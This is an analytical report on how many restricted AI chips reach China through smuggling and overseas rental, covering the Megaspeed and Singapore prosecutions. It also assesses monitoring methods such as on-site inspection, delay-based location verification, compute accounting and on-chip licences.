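Most estimates measure computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both convert a chip to this unit by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. The unit ignores memory and software. It is also easy to confuse with a count of chips, but one B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, equals more than two H100s.

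### Estimates of smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling to China have grown quickly. CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could supply thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. An earlier Epoch AI article put the 2024 total at tens of thousands, compared with about a million Nvidia chips delivered legally, most of them weakened versions. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling would then have supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, or about 10 per cent at the median.

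CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. It used ranges of roughly 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives a total of 120,000 chips a year. Most of the uncertainty is in the volume per seller. Journalists found some sellers who handled dozens of chips a month and others who mentioned deals for thousands.

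Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates all the computing power smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The table compares this with the CNAS estimate and one by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents |
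|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Two of the three estimates rely partly on the third, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria starts from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch uses CNAS's numbers for sellers and their volumes. If CNAS got its numbers wrong, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

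### Epoch's calculation, step by step

Epoch combines two methods. The first follows CNAS in counting sales inside China and gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts from allegations in indictments and the press that particular people or companies diverted chips. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents: 141,000 in a US case against employees of the server builder Supermicro, 111,000 at the Singapore company Megaspeed, and about 30,000 in ten smaller cases.

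Epoch's simulation repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, but a calculation with single values shows roughly how it works. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China. The midpoint, 75 per cent, is about 106,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's range for Megaspeed starts at zero. If half of the missing chips went to China, they would add about 55,000. The smaller cases bring the total to 191,000.

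Epoch also assumes that the reports are about 80 per cent accurate, and that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 per cent of all diversion. The calculation is then

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch's median for this method is 530,000. If the detection rate were 10 per cent, the same calculation would give 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it would give 190,000. Nearly the whole range therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch based its estimate of that rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Excluding Megaspeed lowers the result to about 435,000.

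Epoch is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems too confident, since its 90 per cent range for this method starts at 180,000 and its combined range starts at 290,000. The estimate covers all smuggling into China, including any that bypassed partner countries, and leaves out rented computing power.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed accounts for about two-fifths of the alleged total, although nobody has established that it broke the law. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, Eastland and Diaz describe it as a former spin-off of a Chinese gaming business. Its assets grew roughly 90-fold to almost $3 billion between late 2023 and 2024, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN.

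The Business Times' *Jensen Huang is gone. Nvidia's controls still need explaining* sets out the main figures, mostly from Bloomberg's reporting. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing some 136,000 processors, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia told US officials that its inspections had found the hardware where it should be, but it had counted only about 86,000 processors. Bloomberg found that the count omitted roughly 50,000 sold through a hardware partner. Nvidia later said it had located more equipment in other warehouses, but declined to say how many of the 50,000 this covered.

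The 50,000 figure is therefore the difference between the number of chips in import records and the number in an inventory. Nobody has seen those chips in China. Incomplete counting or diversion could have produced the gap.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, BIS asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. On 24 June, BIS officers and Singapore police did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The authorities had disclosed no charges when they described the case in November 2026.

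Megaspeed kept importing chips after Nvidia's decision. According to Malaysian trade data, it imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. It may have bought them from server makers, which also sell Nvidia's chips.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published findings on 12 November 2026 from an investigation into possible false declarations that police and customs began in February 2025, Financial Express reports. They found that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and they were trying to establish whether the servers then went elsewhere. In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role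 in the company, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues. The ministry said it had asked US agencies for help in getting information from Supermicro and had received little.

Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to count its processors. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the company's hardware had left the country, but the trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed and was checking with customs, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

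On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This is not a finding that they had diverted chips.

One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that the subsidiary had provided financing through Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. The same article cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. If so, Alibaba was renting those chips, and they should be counted separately from any that went to China. Alibaba denies having diverted restricted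 chips. YTL Power, which owns the data centre, calls reports that its sites helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

The likely effect of Megaspeed's listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, expects almost none, because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most Nvidia processors in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that another rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide, and that BIS will now deny Megaspeed's licence applications by default.

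### What the prosecutions cover

Singapore has brought the largest set of criminal cases in a partner country. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), prosecutors accuse three officers of the Aperia group of companies of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, faces charges over two Supermicro purchases in November 2023. He allegedly claimed that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers and lease them out. Police have frozen or seized assets worth about S$56 million, and a single house accounts for nearly all of that value.

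In November 2026 Singapore charged a fifth person, who worked for two of Aperia's customers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. If each server held eight chips, a common configuration, that would be about 7,300 chips.

Singapore's prosecutors do not have to prove that anything reached China, because the alleged offence is lying to the supplier and Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that his investigators did not know for certain whether they had gone further. Even if the buyers are convicted, the servers' final destination could remain unknown.

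US authorities say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. The table gives Epoch's chip counts for the main cases in both countries.

| Case | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | US indictment |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | US plea deal |
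| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | US charges |
| Aperia group | About 10,000 | Singapore charges |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | Singapore charges |

Proven cases set a lower bound on smuggling, because they include only what investigators detected and could bring to court. The total of all allegations may include false accusations and chips that stopped on the way, so Epoch calls it "neither a ceiling nor a floor". The lower bound from proven cases is very low. Of the cases in the table, only Hao Global has ended in a plea deal, which covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China.

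### Why trade data mislead

A chip can be invoiced in one country, assembled into a server in another and used in a third. Nvidia once billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, while chips shipped there made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to a Singapore official cited in Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices. The billing figure therefore overstates how many chips were delivered to Singapore, and the gap between the two figures does not mean that chips vanished from there.

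Malaysia receives large shipments of graphics processors, but many of them may leave again through ordinary trade. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) raised the possibility of smuggling after the country imported about $6.45 billion of the processors in four months. But Malaysia also has factories that import processors and export finished servers. TrendForce (2025) notes that Supermicro's new capacity in Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has an assembly plant there.

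Comparing the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade is more informative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Smugglers have reason to hide a shipment when it leaves Malaysia but much less reason to hide it on arrival, because selling such chips is legal in China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Part of the gap may instead come from servers shipped through Hong Kong, which Malaysia may record as exports to Hong Kong while China records them as imports from Malaysia.

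Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half of one per cent of Epoch's trade gap. The researchers counted only chips that the documents named, so their total leaves out shipments with false customs labels. They also found rare evidence of who ends up with the chips. Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted chips.

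### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips may give Chinese companies about as much computing power as smuggling them, though the evidence is thinner. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil.

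The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* repeats these figures from Nikkei Asia but gives no range or method. If the total includes the rented chips, a quarter means one unit of rented computing power for every three in China. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. At that ratio, the rented computing power would be about 670,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. China's stock will have grown during 2026, so the rented amount would be larger. The projection for 2027 may be too high if BIS refuses many licences under its new rule.

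*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* treats the amount as unknown. Licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, but those renting chips through the cloud have had no such limit, even for Blackwell chips.

Electricity capacity gives a rough check for Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That half, 700 megawatts, could run about 390,000 to 540,000 H100s at 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts a chip, the rate implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster. The real number of AI chips is probably much lower, because data centres also run websites, storage and company software, but Blackwells do more computing than H100s with the same electricity.

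The delay in sending data over long distances seems to matter little when a large training run takes place on rented chips in a single data centre, because those chips exchange far more data with one another than with anyone in China. A passage from ChinaTalk suggests that rented chips are probably not useful for large training runs because of this delay, but one reader objected that it should hardly matter for training. Engineers can also carry the data by plane. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

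### The claim about Blackwell chips

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted on X that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest AI models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

The claim is plausible. In 2025 the Financial Times found Blackwells widely available on China's grey market, and the Supermicro indictment covers some of them. This shows that a Chinese developer could have bought such chips, but not that these four did. DePue cites his own research, and Singh reports no confirmation from the companies or US officials.

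Even if he is right, the companies may not have used smuggled chips. They could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia, as other Chinese developers apparently did, without breaking the rules at the time. To prove smuggling, an investigator would need to know the chips' type and location. Purchase records or training logs could show both.

### Malaysia's rules and the missing data

Malaysia could supply much of the missing information, but it has only begun to collect it. Companies need no permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 they have needed one to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies can still evade this rule by lying about what a shipment contains. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that in June 2026 Malaysian customs intercepted 72 falsely labeled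 servers at the airport, worth $13 million and bound for another Asian country.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said that some tenants of local data centres imported processors and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Renting processors out within the country is different from re-exporting them. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he says he cannot see what law he would use against a company that buys processors for its own use in data centres.

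Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose how many processors they import and how much electricity they use. The minister, Johari, has said that the requirement will cover only processors under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The bill should reach Parliament in 2027. In November 2026 his ministry still had no details from operators about their Chinese customers. Many operators signed confidentiality agreements. Some provide only space, power and cooling, so they may not know who uses the machines.

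Chip import figures would be most useful if officials could match them with later exports and with the machines still on site. For Megaspeed, someone would have to compare the serial numbers in the law firm's inventory with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers. To measure rental, officials would also need to know how much computing power each data centre provides to customers with Chinese owners.

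Investigators could also use serial numbers to estimate the detection rate instead of guessing it. Suppose they recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 processors on sale in China and found 250 of them in shipments the authorities already knew about. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, the authorities would be detecting about a quarter of the trade. Epoch could not make this comparison because the press reports and indictments it used do not show how many chips appear in both.

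Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres as a more permanent source of data. The registry would make large gaps between production and declared use easier to find, but only if China and the partner countries agreed to take part.

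## Can monitoring detect diversion and misuse?

After a sale, a monitor has to find out where the chips are, who is using them and what for. Location is the easiest to check, because an inspector or a timing test can establish it. To identify the users, a monitor has to rely on company records, which a customer can falsify. Purpose is the hardest to check, because data-centre operators often don't know what their customers compute, and customers have good reasons to keep it private.

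Avellar and Grunewald sort ten methods by these questions and rate each of them.

| Question | Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Document tracing | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Where? | On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Where? | Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Where? | Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
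| Where? | Random return requests | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Where? | Delay-based location verification | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| Who? | Stricter customer checks | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
| Who? | Audits of customer checks | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| What for? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
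| What for? | Audits of rented capacity | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

A high rating means state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms, and smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. Medium means a sophisticated opponent has ways around it, and low means an opponent with moderate resources could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. At least one rating, the high one for delay-based verification, looks generous, because they also describe ways to make a chip seem nearer or farther than it is.

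### Documents, visits and returned chips

In document tracing, an auditor compares a chip's export licence, invoice, carrier tracking data and warehouse log, but a careful forger can make these records agree. The trail also tends to end when somebody resells the chips. A few large distributors supply many small resellers, and Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for a reseller's diversion unless they know it is planned. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document tracing is mainly useful for confirming that American companies do not sell directly to forbidden customers.

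An inspector on site can read serial numbers, but a label is weak evidence of what is inside the machine. A stronger check is to switch the chip on and have it sign a message with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This takes longer, so an inspector would test only a sample of the chips. Even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

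Cameras are cheaper than visits, but an operator could replace the footage with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that digitally sign footage and placing each one in view of another. When staff carry a camera on a tour, the auditor can ask them to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras. However, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. A chip inspector who visits only declared data centres could likewise miss an undeclared one.

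Random return requests would let BIS check chips without sending out inspectors. BIS would name a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to courier that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from China in that time. The disruption would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 processors a year, or roughly five. BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise chips with false serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

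### How delay-based location verification works

Delay-based verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to limit how far away it can be.

1. A reference server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
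3. The server stops the clock and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.
4. Other servers do the same. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way:

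5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and the computer around the chip add delay. A chip 300 km away might well take 10 ms to respond. These delays make the circle of possible locations larger than necessary, but the chip is always inside it.

An operator can also delay a chip's response, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick response therefore shows that the chip is near the server, while a slow one could come from a chip nearby or far away. BIS should therefore require proof that chips are in an approved place, and treat a slow or missing response as a reason to investigate.

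The accuracy needed depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden country. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 ms is not in mainland China. Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.3 ms to show that the chip had not crossed it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly says that a regulator may want further evidence for users near the borders of restricted countries.

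Placing a server close to the chips makes the test much more precise. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same 2024 study, estimates less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. Even the higher estimate is less than the value of the 72 servers that Malaysian customs intercepted in June 2026.

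Delay-based verification cannot track chips on a ship or in a warehouse, because a chip must be switched on and connected to respond. Smugglers can therefore divert chips before they are installed. A registry would also help with this, since BIS could ask why a chip that left the factory six months ago had never responded.

A more serious attack uses a relay. A computer in an approved country receives the server's message, forwards it over a fast private line to a chip in a forbidden country, and returns the chip's answer. The signature is genuine, so only the extra delay gives the relay away. The server has to accept somewhat slow answers, or it would keep rejecting honest chips, and the relay can hide within that margin. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how far away a relayed chip can be:

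hidden distance ≈ 100 km × (slowest accepted answer − fastest honest answer, in ms)

### Tests and products

The most informative field test so far shows that locating a chip by network timing depends heavily on how close the measuring devices are. For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented a B200 GPU and had 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public internet measurement network, time their connections to it. They discarded one physically impossible result. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its provider's declared data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which on its own put the chip within 79 km of that device. An older V100 GPU had no usable device that close, and the measurements placed it only within 270 km of its declared site.

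In another measurement, a rented machine that was supposedly in Sofia timed its connections to 48 reference points and received replies from 30. The smallest circle that the timing placed it within had a radius of 3,168 km. The timing could not rule out Reykjavik, and Alpay and Alpay needed other network records to determine where the machine was.

One paper tested a way to recognise each chip by small differences in how quickly its processing units reach its memory, without using the chip's secret keys. The method told two chips of different models apart every time, but for chips of the same model the paper relies on other researchers' work. The paper recommends the method for operators who cooperate, because an operator can refuse to run the test or cut the power.

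Rajaraman and colleagues studied the relay problem in a simulation. Honest answers over ordinary 5G took from about 27 to 57 ms, a variation large enough to hide a long relay. They propose building a 5G radio into the processor's package and running the check over a faster, steadier 5G service. This cut the variation to 2.6 ms, which by their formula could hide about 260 km of distance. The check then rejected every answer relayed from 300 km away, while over ordinary 5G it did so only from 2,000 km. But they simulated a single device on an otherwise empty network, and the design would require a new kind of chip package and a private 5G station at every approved site.

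CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to install Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The American site Colossus 2 alone has more than five times as many. Nvidia also says it will check customers' sites after delivery.

According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small open-source program that sends data about the processors to Nvidia but cannot change their settings. Once a day or on request, the service checks a signed statement of each chip's identity and configuration. This check works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on the H100 or H200. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* (2025) reports that an Nvidia official described the location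 feature as about as accurate as other internet-based services, a comparison that does not give the error in kilometres.

Rajaraman and colleagues object that an operator who installs such a program can also remove it. Nvidia would then see that some chips had stopped reporting, and somebody would have to find out whether they had failed, lost their connection or been taken out of the country. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what it will do to providers that fail to comply.

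### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector does not need to examine every chip to discover that many are missing. If a share *p* of the chips has gone, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is still there is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all there is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an operator has secretly sold 5 per cent of its chips and an inspector asks to see 20, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The table shows the chance in other cases.

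| Share of chips missing | 20 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5 per cent | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 20 per cent | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A sample of 60 chips is about as informative at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000. If testing a chip takes 15 minutes, two inspectors could test 60 in a working day, so even a small agency could manage the sampling. Travelling to the site, gaining access and establishing which chips should be there are likely to take much more effort.

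The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every missing chip. If an operator can fool them half the time and 5 per cent of all the chips are missing, a random check of 60 detects the loss in only about 78 per cent of cases. The calculation also assumes that the list of chips is complete. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed left out roughly 50,000 processors, so a random sample from Nvidia's list could not have included any of them.

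Aarne and Petrie apply the same formula to chips leaving a factory. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, and 1,000 devices had a hidden flaw, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of the flawed devices.

### The record so far

The public smuggling cases suggest that authorities usually discover diversion late. In the cases Rajaraman and colleagues describe, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports to China that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, was not arrested until October 2026. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about their users.

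A 2026 US indictment of three men linked to Supermicro alleges that inspectors were deceived. If proved, this would count against the high rating for site visits. But court cases are a biased sample because they leave out people who decided not to smuggle for fear of an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald blame weak enforcement largely on BIS's outdated technology and on a budget that would be too small even with the $450 million requested for 2027. They propose relying on remote checks and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong. This makes sense if BIS has few inspectors, but it works only if someone follows up on the problems the checks detect.

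### Who is using the chips

Before a sale, an exporter can collect the buyer's registration number, owners, directors and intended use, and compare the names with US sanctions and export-control lists. Commercial software does much of this automatically, but it can find only the connections in its database. A buyer who uses a relative or a newly formed company may not appear there. The check also can't detect changes in ownership after the sale.

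An auditor can verify that an exporter checked its customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a BIS website where sellers would file their customer checks and software would compare the filings with shipping records. If a company had received 5,000 chips and no seller had filed a check on it, BIS would know whom to ask. The proposal would limit audits to customers above a certain number of chips.

Stricter checks also burden honest buyers. International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia, has customers who had already passed background checks and now face another round under the November 2026 rule. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push*, the company's Richard Rudometkin supports measures against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region". He would install Nvidia's tool if it helped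 his customers get approval.

For rented chips, an auditor can use the cloud provider's bills and its logs of which customer had which machines. Avellar and Grunewald multiply the peak speed of each chip by the share of the peak it reached, the time in use and the number of chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s for 30 days and uses 40 per cent of their peak speed gets

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ × 700 ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

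A customer that rents 7,000 H100s for three days reaches the same monthly total. The November 2026 rule limits the capacity a covered company can use, so it would treat the two customers very differently. Auditors would therefore need to know how many chips each customer had at any one time, as well as the monthly total.

A customer that stays below the threshold by splitting its work among unconnected operators also defeats an audit that looks at each operator separately. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This would require competing companies in several countries to agree, and the customer to use a name that can be linked across the companies' records.

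### What the chips compute

The simplest check on a customer's purpose is whether its business explains its use of computing power. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should attract attention. But a large front company with a plausible business would not, so Avellar and Grunewald give this check a low rating.

Hardware activity can help reveal AI training, which draws a lot of power for long periods, keeps the chips busy and sends large amounts of data between them. Ansari reports that, in data centres that cooperated, software using such signals recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work, and it does worse when users spread training over several providers.

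Even software that classified jobs with 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The software also can't distinguish a training run for a weapon from one for a chatbot.

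*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more thorough approach called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what every chip did. Inspectors check parts of it, for instance by rerunning some of the work and comparing the results, and then calculate how much chip time remains unexplained. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it can account for 90 per cent of them, 2.16 million remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported using more than that to train V3, so a secret training run of V3's size on similar chips would need more chip-hours than the site has left unexplained.

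Rerunning the work requires access to the model and data, which a company or government would not give to a rival's inspectors. Scher and Thiergart therefore want it done in a data centre that both sides trust, which they admit would be difficult to arrange. They also propose slowing the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but would be inefficient at joining a large training run, which requires a lot. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that physical inspections could start immediately, while most of the other methods needed years of research.

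All these methods work best against very large training runs. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power. The unexplained 10 per cent in the example would be more than enough to adapt an open-weight model or run a finished one.

### Rules built into the chip

Some researchers want chips to enforce conditions themselves, so that nobody has to discover a breach and then persuade a foreign government to act. A regulator would send the chip a signed licence for a set amount of time or computation. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop unless the regulator had renewed it.

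Ansari compares three ways of building this. The first spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each able to stop part of it. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would use 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but every circuit would be exposed to tampering. The second puts a separate security processor inside a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip and can erase its secrets or disable the chip if someone breaks in. The third and cheapest reuses the H100's existing performance counters. Engineers built these to find faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them.

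Rajaraman and colleagues would make a chip's licence depend on its location. In their design, each successful timing check earns the chip a short lease to keep computing, and the chip stops when the lease expires. An earlier design erased the chip's key after a single failure, which would eventually disable honest chips because about one in a thousand of their answers is too slow. With leases, a stopped chip resumes after its next successful check. The regulator becomes suspicious only if a chip fails nine or more of 1,000 checks. An honest chip would fail that many in about one of every million sets of 1,000 checks, if the failures were unrelated.

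None of these designs is ready. Ansari classes on-chip metering and off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the feature. Even if companies started now, the feature would not be widespread before about 2032. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of the sealed security processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and add to existing chips.

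### Back doors and buyers' trust

If a regulator can switch off a chip, a hostile government or a hacker might be able to as well. Business Standard reports that American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about back doors (hidden ways into a system). Nvidia replied, "There is no kill switch", and said that its tracking service could only read data from the chips.

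That answer covers location reporting but not the licences described above, which are designed to work as off-switches. Ansari thinks the main objection to these licences is political, since many states would refuse to give one government such power. Partner governments saw a recent example of what they might be accepting when Anthropic's Fable became unavailable in a single evening in June 2026. An off-switch would also remove much of the protection they now get from owning their chips.

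Supporters reply that a chip need not reveal its exact location. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it could measure its own position and report only that it is inside an approved area. Supporters also say that governments could share the power to renew licences, so that no single government could disable a country's chips.

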